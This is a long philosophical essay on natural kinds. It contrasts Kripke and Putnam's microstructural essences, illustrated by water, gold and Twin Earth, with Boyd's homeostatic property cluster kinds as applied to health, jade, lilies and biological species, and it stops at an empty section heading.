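# Homeostatic property cluster kinds, microstructural essences and the extension of value concepts

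## Kinds defined by a hidden structure

In the philosophy of science, a kind is a grouping of things that supports prediction and explanation. Gold and tigers are kinds, and monarchies may be too. Philosophers disagree about what makes a thing a member of its kind. On one account, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s, the members of a kind such as water share a microstructural essence, a hidden structure that all and only the members have and that explains their observable properties. Richard Boyd argued that many other kinds, including species and moral goodness, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together for causal reasons. The choice between the two accounts matters most when people meet an unforeseen case or adopt a better picture of the world, and have to work out what a word such as "water" or "good" now applies to.

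We use kinds such as copper to make predictions and find explanations. A chemist who has found that several samples of copper conduct electricity can expect the next sample to conduct it too. Someone who has found that several objects in a kitchen drawer conduct electricity has no such reason to expect it of the next object. Philosophers call a category projectible when properties found in some members can reliably be expected in others, so copper is projectible, unlike the contents of the drawer. The chemist will also suppose that something the copper samples have in common explains why they conduct electricity.

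In the late seventeenth century the English philosopher John Locke distinguished two things that this "something in common" might be. The nominal essence of gold is the idea that people attach to the name, that of a yellow, heavy, malleable metal that melts in fire. The real essence is the inner constitution on which the colour, the weight and the rest depend. Locke thought that people have to sort things by their nominal essences because they do not know the real ones. Chemists have since discovered that every atom of gold has 79 protons in its nucleus, and that much of the behaviour of gold follows from this. Their discoveries raised a possibility that Locke had rejected, that the word "gold" had always applied to whatever has the real essence.

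### What a word applies to and what people believe

The extension of a word is the set of all the things it correctly applies to. The extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. A word's extension is different from the description people associate with it. To take a stock example, if every creature with a heart also has a kidney, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, even though the descriptions differ.

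Can the reverse happen, with one description and two extensions? Until the 1970s most philosophers assumed that it could not. As Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, recount, virtually all theories of reference were then description theories, on which the descriptions that competent speakers associate with a term, usually descriptions of superficial and observable properties, determine what the term refers to. Putnam had held a version of this view. In 1962, as Wikforss, in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?*, notes, Putnam classed "man" and "crow" as cluster terms, words that get their meaning from a cluster of associated properties. (That is a theory about meaning, and the cluster consists of what speakers associate with a word. Boyd's clusters are out in the world, whether or not anybody has noticed them.)

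Kripke attacked description theories with cases of error. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in January 1970, he supposes that an optical illusion, common wherever there are gold mines, has made a blue metal look yellow to everybody. When the illusion is discovered, the newspapers will announce that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. People believed that gold was yellow, and that belief could be false while the word still applied to the same metal. People have also made the opposite mistake with iron pyrites, or fool's gold, which looks just like gold to the uninitiated but is a completely different substance. Similarly, Kripke argues that if the explorers who first described tigers were deceived about the number of legs, and tigers have three, it would be odd to conclude that there are no tigers.

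Ignorance is as much a problem for description theories as error is. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same idea of both, that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm", the word applied to elms and not to beeches. He attributed this to a division of linguistic labour among speakers. Many people wear gold rings, but only a few of them can test whether a ring is gold. The rest use the word "gold" successfully because they can rely on those few.

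### From samples to structure

Philosophers usually speak of a single Kripke–Putnam theory of what fixes a word's extension if descriptions do not. In *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names is Not the Same as Kripke's* (2007), Hacking objects to treating their views as one theory, but grants that both philosophers deny that a description, or a cluster of properties, gives the meaning of a kind's name. Putnam's version is easier to set out in steps.

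Putnam's account begins with someone pointing to a glass and saying that this liquid is water. The speaker assumes that it is the same liquid as most of the stuff other people have been calling "water", and if the glass turns out to contain gin, the definition doesn't apply. For Putnam, two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important physical properties, normally those that specify what the stuff ultimately consists of and how the arrangement of its parts produces its look, taste and behaviour. Nobody has to know these properties when the word comes into use, and finding them may take centuries. Once chemists have found them, it becomes clear that the word has applied from the start to anything with that inner structure, however it looks.

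Putnam also gave the idea a logical form, using the notion of a possible world, meaning a complete way that things could have been. Let *s* be the liquid in the glass in the actual world. Then, for every possible world *W* and every thing *x* in *W*:

*x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as *s*.

In this formula, *s* stays fixed across possible worlds. Putnam rejected the alternative reading, on which water in each world would be whatever liquid filled the glass in that world, and "water" would pick out different liquids in different worlds. On his account, "water" is what Kripke calls a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world in which it refers to anything.

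The best-known argument for this is Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet very much like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell XYZ from water. It quenches thirst and falls as rain, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets, but after analyzing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

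Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, when no one on either planet could have done the chemistry. A speaker on Earth and an exact counterpart on Twin Earth have the same beliefs, feelings and thoughts, and they associate the same descriptions with "water". Putnam held that the word nevertheless had different extensions, H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, just as it did two centuries later. He concluded that philosophers had to give up either the idea that knowing a word's meaning is purely a matter of one's own psychological state or the idea that meaning determines extension.

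Some philosophers do not share Putnam's reaction to the story, and researchers have since put such cases to ordinary speakers. The doubters ask why we shouldn't call XYZ water if it did everything that water does. In *Water has a microstructural essence after all*, Carl Hoefer and Genoveva Martí concede that intuitions waver if we stipulate that the two liquids agree in every observable property, past and future. But they think this stipulation contradicts the rest of the story. The visitors discovered by experiment that the liquid was XYZ, so XYZ and water must behave differently in at least one experiment. This is a good answer for chemists, but it has less force for somebody who cares about water only as a drink and could reasonably ignore a difference that shows up only in a laboratory.

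Kripke further argued that water is necessarily H2O, even though people had to find this out by investigation. Many philosophers had inferred that because it was a discovery, it might have been otherwise. Kripke's model was the planet Venus. Observers named a bright body in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, and astronomers later found that the two were one planet. Given that they are one planet, Hesperus could not have existed without being Phosphorus, although people could have given those names to two different bodies. Someone who says "It might have turned out either way" is expressing a lack of knowledge, as they would be if they said it of an unproved theorem in mathematics. Kripke took the same view of the discoveries that heat is the motion of molecules and that gold is the element with atomic number 79, holding that they are true in every possible world.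 By the same reasoning, a possible world whose lakes contain XYZ has no water in its lakes.

If Archimedes had owned a piece of metal that passed every ancient test for gold but that a modern laboratory would reject, he would have called it gold. On Putnam's view this would have been a mistake even in Archimedes' own Greek, because the Greek word already applied to whatever had the hidden structure of ordinary pieces of gold. Archimedes would also have had reason to accept the correction, because he could have watched the piece behave unlike the others in some experiment, perhaps by separating into two metals when it melted. Re-extension means settling what a concept applies to after new knowledge or new cases have unsettled its old use. If Putnam is right, re-extending "gold" is a matter of research, because there is one answer, which was fixed before anyone knew it and which people can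 discover.

### When the samples do not match

This depends on the samples sharing a structure, and sometimes they don't. People apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam, who used the example, thought that the two structures produced the same texture, but Hoefer and Martí point out that simple tests of colour and hardness can tell the minerals apart. Even so, people used one word for both without suspecting that jade was a less unified kind than gold.

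The word "jade" continued to apply to both minerals, but scientists mostly came to use "jadeite" and "nephrite" instead. A mineralogist who learns something about the chemistry of jadeite cannot expect it to hold of nephrite, so for many purposes jade is not projectible. Jade also has no single inner structure that a new stone could be compared with. If miners dug up a third greenish stone that carved just as well, jewellers might call it jade or not, and a chemical analysis would not show either choice to be a mistake.

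Putnam's account was always conditional on the samples sharing a hidden structure. If they do, that structure generally settles what belongs to the kind. Putnam wrote that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. If the liquids in the lakes had turned out to have many different structures, hidden structure would have been irrelevant, and anything with enough of the superficial characteristics would have been water. Diseases range from those like tuberculosis, whose cases share a cause, to those whose typical cases share only a set of symptoms.

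Speakers cannot tell by reflection whether the condition holds. In *Naming natural kinds*, Wikforss argues against the view that "water" is a natural kind term because of semantic features that speakers can know about without investigating the world. On the alternative view, it is a natural kind term only if investigation shows that the stuff itself is a natural kind. The example of jade suggests why one might reject the first view. A user of "jade" and a user of "gold" could have had exactly the same intentions, so only the rocks themselves would determine which word was a natural kind term.

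Putnam held that samples count as the same stuff if they agree in *important* properties. He also explicitly conceded, though this has had less attention, that importance is relative to interests. If explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, Putnam thought that whether they were tigers would depend on the context. This hardly matters for gold, because nearly everyone who asks whether a ring is gold has the same sort of property in mind. But where people's interests diverge, they cannot learn whether structure was what they cared about just by discovering what the structure is.

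### The dispute over water

Water may be a less clear example of a kind defined by hidden structure than philosophers have suggested for fifty years. In *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, Häggqvist and Wikforss (2018) argue that the Kripke–Putnam theory of kind words depends on the doctrine that kinds have microstructural essences, and that this doctrine is untenable. They do not think that Boyd's clusters rescue the theory either. They suggest returning to a more sophisticated form of descriptivism, which uses a weighted cluster of properties that need not all be superficial.

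Häggqvist and Wikforss argue in part that "H2O" gives only water's composition, the proportions in which hydrogen and oxygen combine, and not its structure. Propanol and isopropanol have the same formula, C3H8O, but are different substances because their atoms are arranged differently. Liquid water is also more than a collection of H2O molecules. At any moment some molecules are splitting into ions, while others link into chains and clusters that keep breaking up and re-forming, at rates that change with temperature and pressure. Häggqvist and Wikforss conclude that water has many structures and that it is better to stop talking about *the* structure of water.

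Hoefer and Martí accept nearly all of this chemistry, but they add that under given conditions a body of water always reaches the same mixture of molecules, ions and clusters. Even a bucket of perfectly separate H2O molecules, if someone could prepare one, would after a while become ordinary, very pure water. They therefore count it as essential to water that it consists predominantly of H2O molecules, in whatever arrangements such molecules settle into, and they call the arrangements themselves "fine-print details". Hendry (2006) had argued similarly in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*. He treated gold as the easy case, since atomic number determines what the names of elements refer to. For water, the harder case, he proposed that it is the substance that forms when H2O molecules come together and interact spontaneously.

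In *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, Häggqvist (2022) replies that an essence is supposed to explain the familiar properties of the kind. But water's high boiling point, its conductivity and the fact that ice floats depend on how the particles interact. Hoefer and Martí treat these interactions as a detail, and nobody has yet explained them from the structure of a single molecule. Häggqvist adds that one can believe in molecules and ions, and in what chemists say about them, without believing in essences, so people can keep a kind after finding out that it has no essence.

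Häggqvist seems right that the formula explains less than philosophers have assumed. Hoefer and Martí's version is still good enough to determine what "water" applies to in nearly every case. Liquids that are mostly H2O behave alike under like conditions, and a liquid that only resembles them will sooner or later behave differently. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, is harder to classify. It kills people who drink it in place of ordinary water for long enough. Since 1923 the international body that governs chemical names has classified elements by atomic number, which makes heavy hydrogen a form of hydrogen and heavy water a form of H2O. The philosopher Paul Needham nevertheless insists that the isotopic variants are different substances. As Häggqvist observes, both sides agree that the two liquids exist and have different properties. They disagree about where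 to draw a line, and it is hard to see what further experiment would settle it. So even for "water", chemists could not settle every case by discovery alone.

Hoefer and Martí are harder to resist on how words refer. When Europeans first named platinum, any description they could have given would also have fitted palladium, yet they were naming the metal in their hands. Once chemists know what platinum is, a cluster of descriptions can get the extension right, but only because someone has added the essential property to it.

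Their argument also applies beyond chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* separates the question of what kinds are from the question of how kind words refer, and the idea that a word's extension can depend on a nature its users do not know does not require that nature to be a microstructure. Hoefer and Martí imagine explorers who dig up similar objects from a vanished culture, take them for tools and name them without knowing what they were for. Years later, scholars work out the function. They extend the name to objects that look quite different but did the same job, and withdraw it from look-alikes that were only ornaments. The objects' function fixed the extension of the explorers' word all along.

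Hoefer and Martí make no claim about biological kinds, because they believe that a simple account based on genetic essences fails there. Value words are even less like chemical terms than biological words are. People can point to many examples of goodness or well-being, and some of their beliefs about those examples are surely wrong, as some beliefs about gold were. But they cannot know in advance whether the examples share one underlying nature, as samples of gold do, or have two or twenty. This raises the question of which concepts behave like "water" when people learn more about the world, and what happens to the ones that do not.

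## Boyd's definition of a property cluster kind

A group of things can support prediction even when its members share no single inner structure. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) lists eleven conditions that he thinks many kinds satisfy in the sciences that study complex things, and he adds a twelfth in an addendum. The essay is mainly about ethics, but the conditions belong to the philosophy of science and can be assessed without a view about morality. Boyd calls what they describe a homeostatic property cluster, and philosophers now speak of HPC kinds. An HPC kind is defined by properties that often occur together and the causes that keep them together. The term "homeostatic" comes from physiology, where homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, for example, nearly constant while the weather changes.

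### The cluster and its causes

Boyd's example is health, and he leaves readers to check the conditions. Suppose that healthy people tend to sleep well, have plenty of energy, heal quickly and recover easily from infections. The first condition is that such properties occur together in an important number of cases, though not necessarily in all of them, since some healthy people sleep badly.

Condition 2 concerns why the properties occur together. In an HPC kind, some of the properties tend to support others, or underlying processes maintain them, or both. A cause or process that tends to keep the properties of a cluster together is a homeostatic mechanism. Health seems to involve both mutual support and underlying processes. People who sleep well have more energy, people with more energy exercise more, and exercise helps them sleep. Hormones and the immune system also affect healing, energy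 and sleep at the same time. By contrast, if a collector keeps only beetles that are both large and green, size and colour will go together as a statistical artefact in the collector's drawers, and perhaps nowhere else.

Condition 3 requires that, when many of the properties occur together with their mechanisms, they produce effects that are important in theory or in practice. For instance, a patient who has most of the properties of health is more likely to survive a major operation, which is why surgeons ask about more than the organ they will operate on.

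Conditions 4 and 5 are about the word. People apply a term to things in which most of the properties cluster, but nobody can work out the term's definition by reflecting on its meaning. The definition is all or part of the cluster, together with some or all of the mechanisms. Which of them belong in it is a question for research, and often a hard one. Because the mechanisms can be part of the definition, something can have several of the right properties for the wrong reasons. Someone who has taken amphetamines may be full of energy, but a doctor would not infer that this person's wounds will heal quickly. (Philosophers have since disagreed about which causes count as the mechanism.)

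Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, reaches the same account by starting from an older view, on which a natural kind has necessary and sufficient conditions, or properties that all and only its members have. Even on that view, a kind such as gold is useful to science because its defining property is correlated with many others. Boyd suggests letting the whole family of correlated properties define the kind, instead of singling out one or two of them. We can then also allow families of properties that often, but not always, occur together. Boyd describes what unites such a cluster as "causal rather than conceptual".

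Boyd was answering Ian Hacking, who had complained that realists were applying the notion of a natural kind to almost everything. In *On Boyd* (1991), Hacking nevertheless welcomed the clusters as the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds. He denied only that the philosophers in his own history of the subject had ever cared about necessary and sufficient conditions. John Stuart Mill thought a real kind had an almost inexhaustible number of properties that do not follow from one another. Bertrand Russell compared natural kinds to neighbourhoods in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness without measuring distance. Hacking thought Boyd's clusters explained Russell's comparison and helped to defend Mill's idea.

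### Clusters of meanings and clusters of causes

Boyd took the form of his definitions from the ordinary language philosophers, who used Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on games as a model. In the passage that *Games and Family Resemblances* (2009) examines, Wittgenstein claims that no feature is common to everything we call a game. Games are instead connected by "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing", like the resemblances between members of a family.

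On the theories Boyd describes, a term applies to anything that has enough of the properties in a cluster. Our concept determines which properties are in the cluster, how much weight each has and which combinations are enough, so competent speakers can know all this without investigating anything. The concept may leave some cases undecided. Ordinary language philosophers saw nothing wrong with this vagueness in everyday speech, and contrasted it with the artificial precision that the logical positivists wanted.

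Which properties belong to one of Boyd's clusters depends on causes in the world, so research can reveal that a property no speaker had ever thought of is central to the kind. Nobody could discover this about games by experiment, but doctors discovered something similar about health. Blood pressure was no part of anyone's idea of health until physicians could measure it, and people whose blood pressure is dangerously high often feel well. Doctors still count them as less healthy because high pressure damages the arteries and makes strokes more likely. This is a plausible instance of Boyd's observation that medical theory can decide problem cases about health in ways that seem counterintuitive at first.

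Kripke's cases of error do not count against Boyd's clusters in the way they count against clusters of descriptions. People can be wrong about many of the properties that go with health and still talk about health, because the cluster is not a list of their beliefs.

Hacking objects that Boyd conflates "property cluster term" with "family resemblance word". Wittgenstein was deliberately contrasting words like "game" with the names of biological species, which are Boyd's favourite examples, so he was not one of Boyd's opponents. This seems historically right, and it clarifies the contrast between the two sorts of cluster. Boyd goes further than the contrast requires and doubts that any word fits the ordinary-language model, because he doubts that any significant truths hold purely in virtue of our concepts. A reader can accept his account of health without sharing these doubts, and can still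 think that what counts as a game is partly up to us.

### Things that have only part of the cluster

Under condition 6, there may be things, or at least there could be under the laws of nature, that have only some of the properties or only some of the mechanisms. Conditions 7 and 8 explain how to classify them, which requires judging how much each property or mechanism matters rather than just counting properties. That is a theoretical question, and the answer typically depends on particular facts about how the mechanisms work, the surrounding conditions and what the rest of the cluster can still do.

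The sickle-cell gene is an example, though not one of Boyd's. A single copy rarely causes symptoms, and it protects against severe malaria. In a region with a lot of malaria, people with one copy may well be healthier than their neighbours, but in a region without malaria the gene gives them no advantage and occasionally does some harm. Their blood is the same in both places, so whether the gene makes them more or less healthy depends on where they live.

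Boyd concludes that the same partial cluster will typically be classified differently in different possible worlds, even when the kind clearly exists in the actual world. Putnam's formula for "water" avoids this result because it makes structure decisive in every possible world. To decide whether something belongs to an HPC kind, we may need to know a good deal about its surroundings as well as the thing itself.

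### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Boyd's condition 9 is that there will be many cases in which no rational consideration favours either counting a thing as a member of the kind or excluding it, even given all the relevant facts and all the true theories. This is extensional indeterminacy. It is easy to confuse with ordinary ignorance, because in both cases people cannot answer yes or no.

The following example is an invented illustration. Suppose that half of the things of a certain sort contain a mechanism that tends to produce five properties. A thing that has the mechanism has each property with probability 0.9, and a thing without it has each property with probability 0.1. Suppose too that, once we know whether the mechanism is there, learning about one property tells us nothing further about the others. Before anyone looks at a thing, the odds that it has the mechanism are 1 to 1. Each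 property that it turns out to have multiplies these odds by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), and each property that it turns out to lack divides them by 9. If it has *k* of the five properties, then

odds for the mechanism = 9^*k* ÷ 9^(5 − *k*) = 9^(2*k* − 5) to 1.

The odds that a thing has the mechanism are therefore 729 to 1 if it has four of the five properties, but only 9 to 1 if it has three, so one in ten things with three properties will lack the mechanism. If having the mechanism is what makes something a member of the kind, an investigator cannot be sure whether a thing with three properties is a member. The investigator can remove this ignorance by opening the thing up and looking for the mechanism.

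In a variant of the example, one mechanism, M1, sustains the first three properties and another, M2, sustains the other two. Nearly everything that has one mechanism also has the other, so the five properties still cluster and the kind is still useful. An investigator then finds a thing that has M1 but lacks M2 and, as expected, has only the first three properties. Is it a member of the kind?

Whether the thing is a member may have an answer. If the effects that people care about all come from M1, for instance, that would be a reason to count it as a member. But if some of the important effects depend on M1 and others on M2, membership may still be open even when the investigator knows this and has nothing left to discover. If the thing has three of the five properties, the figure 0.6 measures how closely it resembles a typical member, not a probability of membership that some further test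 could raise or lower.

People who disagree about a real case may not know whether the question has an answer. Boyd does not take every stubborn dispute as a sign of indeterminacy. Writing about morality, Boyd points out that research into any complex and politically controversial subject is slow and easily distorted, so some questions that have answers may go unanswered for a long time. A better sign of indeterminacy would be a disagreement that continued after both sides had agreed about the properties, the mechanisms and their effects.

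### Why a sharper definition would mislead

According to Boyd's condition 10, the causal importance of the cluster and its mechanisms makes the kind a natural one. According to condition 11, a stricter definition that made the term significantly less vague would stop it from picking out a natural kind, because anyone who used the term would have to treat irrelevant distinctions as important or ignore similarities that matter for explanation and prediction.

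This can happen with the thing that has M1 alone. If we rule that it is a member, people who rely on the ruling will wrongly expect it to have the two properties that M2 sustains. If we rule that it isn't, they will not expect the three properties that M1 sustains, though it has them. We can avoid both errors by reporting that the thing has M1 but not M2. Boyd's general advice is to be precise about borderline cases by describing in detail how they are like and unlike typical members, since a more exact boundary adds nothing to such a description.

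Boyd supports the point with a thought experiment about health. Suppose researchers are comparing medical treatments, and their statistical methods require them to say which of any two patients is healthier, even where medical theory doesn't determine this. To take an invented case, one treatment for back pain scores 8 out of 10 for pain relief and 4 for energy, and another scores 5 and 7. If the two scores count equally, the treatments tie at 12. If pain relief counts double, the first wins 20 to 17, and if energy counts double, the second wins 19 to 16. The researchers will try to choose a rule that favours neither result, perhaps by agreeing on the weights before they see any data.

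In Boyd's view, a natural kind should bias our generalizations, in a non-pejorative sense of "bias". Chemists who sort metals into copper, zinc and so on come to expect some regularities and not others, and the categories are good ones because the expected regularities do occur. The researchers, by contrast, want their rule not to influence their generalizations. This suggests that they do not think the rule reveals where health really begins. They need some rule to finish the study, and another would have done as well.

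This argument works only if medical theory cannot settle how to weight pain against energy. If one weighting predicted ten-year survival, doctors would have a reason to adopt it that had nothing to do with neutrality, and research would have made the notion of health more definite, as condition 5 allows. Where risk rises smoothly, however, a cut-off remains partly a convention. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, and millions of people were newly classified as having the condition without any change in their arteries.

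Boyd argues that realists, who think science describes a world largely independent of our theories, should expect vagueness of this sort. Some philosophers would instead take it to show that a kind is a human invention. On Boyd's view, if the causes that hold a cluster together can be partly present, a category that matches those causes will have borderline cases. Biological species are his main example, since evolutionary theory predicts populations intermediate between an old species and a new one. Boyd therefore accepts that bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, fails for some statements about HPC kinds.

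### Definitions whose properties change

Condition 12, in the addendum, allows the properties in a definition to change over time. Boyd holds that a property cluster persists the way a historical process does. Belonging to the kind means taking part in the current stage of the cluster. The requirements for belonging may therefore change even though the kind keeps the same definition.

English illustrates this, though the example is not Boyd's. Most people today would struggle to follow the words, sounds and grammar of the English spoken in 1400. Yet the features of the language occurred together in each generation because children learned them from the adults around them, and an unbroken chain of such learning connects the English of 1400 with today's. A list of the words and rules in use in 1400, or of those in use now, would be a poor definition of English.

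For Boyd, a cluster can lose its identity when it changes, and whether it does depends on what is useful for explanation and induction. To explain why English speakers write "knight" with a *k* and a *gh*, a linguist has to treat medieval and modern English as stages of one language, because the spelling records sounds that speakers have since dropped. In other cases, there is no exact answer. Latin turned into Italian, but there was no year in which children stopped learning Latin and began learning Italian.

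Boyd added the condition because of species, in which the barriers to interbreeding can evolve, and he proposes to apply it to moral goodness. It makes the account more realistic but also harder to test. Whenever a proposed definition stops fitting, a defender can reply that the cluster's properties have changed. That reply works only if a causal history leads from the old properties to the new ones, and critics are entitled to ask what that history is. Gold doesn't raise this problem, because an atom that gained or lost a proton would no longer be gold.

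### The accommodation thesis

A kind without sharp boundaries can still be projectible. In the invented example with a single mechanism, only about 59 per cent of the things that have the mechanism have all five properties (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). Yet each property is good evidence for the others. The probability that a thing has any particular property is 0.5 before it is examined, and rises to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) once an investigator finds one of the other properties. Boyd did not say how strong such connections have to be. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* develops his notion of co-occurrence using information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one thing from another. A standard measure from that theory is zero bits for unrelated properties and one bit when finding out about one property would remove all doubt about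 the other. For any two of the five properties in the example, it is about 0.32 bits.

Boyd uses his accommodation thesis to explain why some categories work so well. Accommodation is the fit between our categories and the causes that make our predictions and explanations succeed. Boyd argues that successful prediction and explanation always depend on this fit, in mature sciences as much as in young ones. Any body of data is compatible with many theories, and scientists take only the plausible ones seriously. They judge plausibility by what they already believe about the world, and new evidence may overturn those beliefs. So they can't decide which generalizations to trust by a method that is justified without any experience. For the same reason, the categories they use to state those generalizations must be open to revision.

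How closely a category must fit the causes depends on what people use it for. Boyd contrasts "gene", which should have few conventional features, with "fish fork", whose definition can be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State is a mixed case. The law requires consent, a psychological notion that people also use to explain behaviour, but its rules about which clergy may conduct a wedding could easily have been different.

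On this view, people's interests also help determine the boundaries of a kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) describe Boyd's natural kinds as products of an interaction between human interests in classifying and the way things are in nature, which they see as a departure from the traditional idea that natural kinds are entirely objective features of the world. However, the interests do not make the predictions come true. A gardener may want all red flowers to need the same soil, but that does not make "red flower" a useful category for choosing soil.

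Accommodation does not require exact definitions, even in chemistry, the home of the microstructural account. Boyd and Boyd (2019), in *Natural Kinds and Ceteris Paratis Generalizations*, discuss electronegativity, roughly the tendency of an atom to draw shared electrons towards itself. Chemists have proposed several definitions since the 1930s without agreeing on a precise one. They still rely on the concept, for example when they expect a stronger bond between two atoms that differ in electronegativity. The regularities need not hold in most cases either. The 1979 paper that introduced Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a method of joining molecules that later earned a share of a Nobel Prize, reported only fourteen examples. Other chemists took these as a reason to try variations. Boyd and Boyd argue that such a generalization is valuable if it holds often enough to guide an expert's guesses. This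 is a weaker form of projectibility than copper has.

### Two kinds of definition

In 1999, Boyd distinguished between programmatic and explanatory definitions. A programmatic definition identifies a kind by its role in a practice of prediction and explanation. An explanatory definition states which properties of the kind's members enable it to play that role. Nineteenth-century chemists could define an element programmatically by its place in a system that predicted how substances combine. Atomic number provides the explanatory definition because it explains why the system works. A programmatic definition of health might refer to whatever doctors rely on when they predict how well a patient will cope with illness and injury. The explanatory definition would describe the property cluster and its mechanisms, as far as they are known.

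The distinction helps to explain how people can disagree about what health consists in while still discussing the same thing. If they share the programmatic definition and are looking for the explanatory one, either can show the other to be wrong by making better predictions. If they also disagree about what the concept is for, more medical research may not settle the dispute.

In *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014), the philosopher Ruth Millikan denies that any notion of definition, including Boyd's programmatic one, applies to natural kind terms. Much of Boyd's account could be kept without the word "definition". His claims that certain properties cluster, that certain causes hold them together and that people make successful predictions as a result would be just as true if no one regarded the cluster as defining anything.

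An explanatory definition can be a microstructure, as it is for gold, or a cluster of properties. Philosophers have often overlooked this and taken Boyd to claim that all natural kinds are HPC kinds. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes Hilary Kornblith, an early supporter, as saying that Boyd's model may fit all natural kinds, and two later philosophers as reporting a near-consensus that natural kinds just are such clusters. Magnus argues that this popular version differs from Boyd's own. The accommodation thesis is the more general of Boyd's two ideas, and it is compatible with Putnam's treatment of gold. Finding out whether a concept works like "gold" or like "health" therefore requires examining the causes behind that concept, since Boyd's theory does not answer the question in advance.

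### Natural for one practice and not for another

Because accommodation is a fit between categories and what people do with them, Boyd holds that a kind is natural only with respect to some discipline or practice. The category of jade is of little use to a mineralogist but of more use to a carver or a gemologist. Jadeite and nephrite are both unusually tough because their crystals or fibres interlock, so a carver who has cut thin, delicate shapes from one piece of jade can expect the next piece to survive the same treatment. Jade is therefore projectible for the carver's purposes, and the interlocking explains why. If miners found a third greenish stone, the carver would have a reason to call it jade or not, depending on how it behaved under the tools.

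Garden lilies are a similar case. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, and tulips still belong to it, but gardeners don't call any of these lilies. They do use the word for daylilies, which botanists put in a different family. Gardeners care about what a plant looks like, when it flowers and how to look after it. Ancestry is an imperfect guide to all of that, so their category can be useful for designing a flower bed even if it is a bad one for studying evolution.

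A category counts as natural only if the practice that uses it involves predictions or explanations that could fail, and the category helps people get them right. Without this requirement, nearly any category could count as natural, since there is a practice for nearly everything. The fish fork does poorly by this standard. Hacking had a different worry, that Boyd put too much weight on prediction and explanation. He thought natural kinds were distinguished by what people can do with them, such as melt, breed, mine or cultivate them. The two views are closer than Hacking makes them sound, because Boyd's third condition mentions effects of practical importance, and nobody can cultivate lilies for long without forming some expectations about them.

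People who ask whether something is really a lily may therefore need to explain why they want to know. Vets warn cat owners about true lilies and daylilies, which can both destroy a cat's kidneys, but worry much less about peace lilies, which mainly irritate the mouth. It makes sense for a vet, but not a botanist, to class daylilies with true lilies, and both could be right while agreeing on every fact about the plants.

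## Species and social kinds without a shared inner structure

Kripke and Putnam discussed tigers alongside gold and water, and expected biologists to discover an inner structure that makes something a tiger. Most philosophers of biology now think there is no such structure. Yet species are among the most useful categories in science, and a vet who has treated a few hundred cats can predict a great deal about the next one. Boyd's account is meant to explain how species can be so useful without a shared inner structure.

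### The search for an inner essence

A microstructural essence has to be present in every member of a species and in nothing else. For humans, the number of chromosomes meets neither condition. Most people have 46, but people with Down's syndrome usually have 47, and Reeves's muntjac, a small Asian deer, also has 46. Visible traits don't meet the conditions either, since some tigers are born without orange fur and zebras, like tigers, have stripes.

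A DNA test can identify a species very reliably without detecting an essence, because it needs only a marker that is common in the species and rare elsewhere. A tiger cub with a mutation in the marker would fail the test but would still be a tiger, born of tigers and able to breed with them. Even if every tiger alive today shared some stretch of DNA, their descendants could lose it and remain tigers. Brigandt, in *Natural Kinds in Evolution and Systematics*, gives this as a reason why no internal feature can define a species, even if it is useful for telling species apart.

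*When Traditional Essentialism Fails* (Wilson, Barker and Brigandt 2007) argues that variation within a species is a more basic problem for essentialism than a shortage of universal traits. Chemists can usually ignore the differences between two samples of copper, but biologists can't ignore the differences between tigers, because natural selection depends on them and stops acting on a trait once every tiger has the same version. Treating the differences as departures from a standard tiger leaves out one of the main causes of tigers' evolution.

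The consensus is that an animal is a platypus because of its ancestry or its relations to other organisms, not because of any inner trait. The philosopher Michael Devitt disagrees with this view, which he calls "Historical Essentialism" in *Historical Biological Essentialism* (2018). *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (Devitt 2008) had argued that the essence of a species is at least partly an underlying inner property, and mostly a genetic one. For example, descent explains where Indian rhino calves got their one horn and African rhino calves their two, but something inside each calf must make its horn or horns grow. Devitt concludes that explanations of biologists' generalizations about a species must mention its inner nature.

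Devitt also thinks that biologists' definitions of "species" do not count against his view, because they mainly concern what makes a group a species rather than a local variety or a genus, not what makes a particular animal a rhino. His later book, *Biological Essentialism*, limits the view to species other than microbes, according to the review of the same name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

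Devitt is surely right that horns have internal causes, but the same internal cause need not be present in every rhino. Two people can be equally tall because of different combinations of genes. Devitt (2021), in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, denies that such variation refutes intrinsic essentialism, and a defender could let the essence be a range of genomes. But a range wide enough to include every rhino, past and future, would be hard to distinguish from a property cluster, and we would still need some other fact to explain why the range ends where it does.

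Research on stem cells is another reason to be cautious about inferring a shared inner cause from a shared ability. Stem cells can renew themselves for a long time and produce other types of cell, and biologists looked for a pattern of gene activity that would explain these abilities in all stem cells. Wilson and colleagues report that three such studies each produced a large set of genes, with only one gene common to all three sets. Whether a cell keeps behaving as a stem cell also depends partly on the chemicals and other cells around it.

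### What holds a species together

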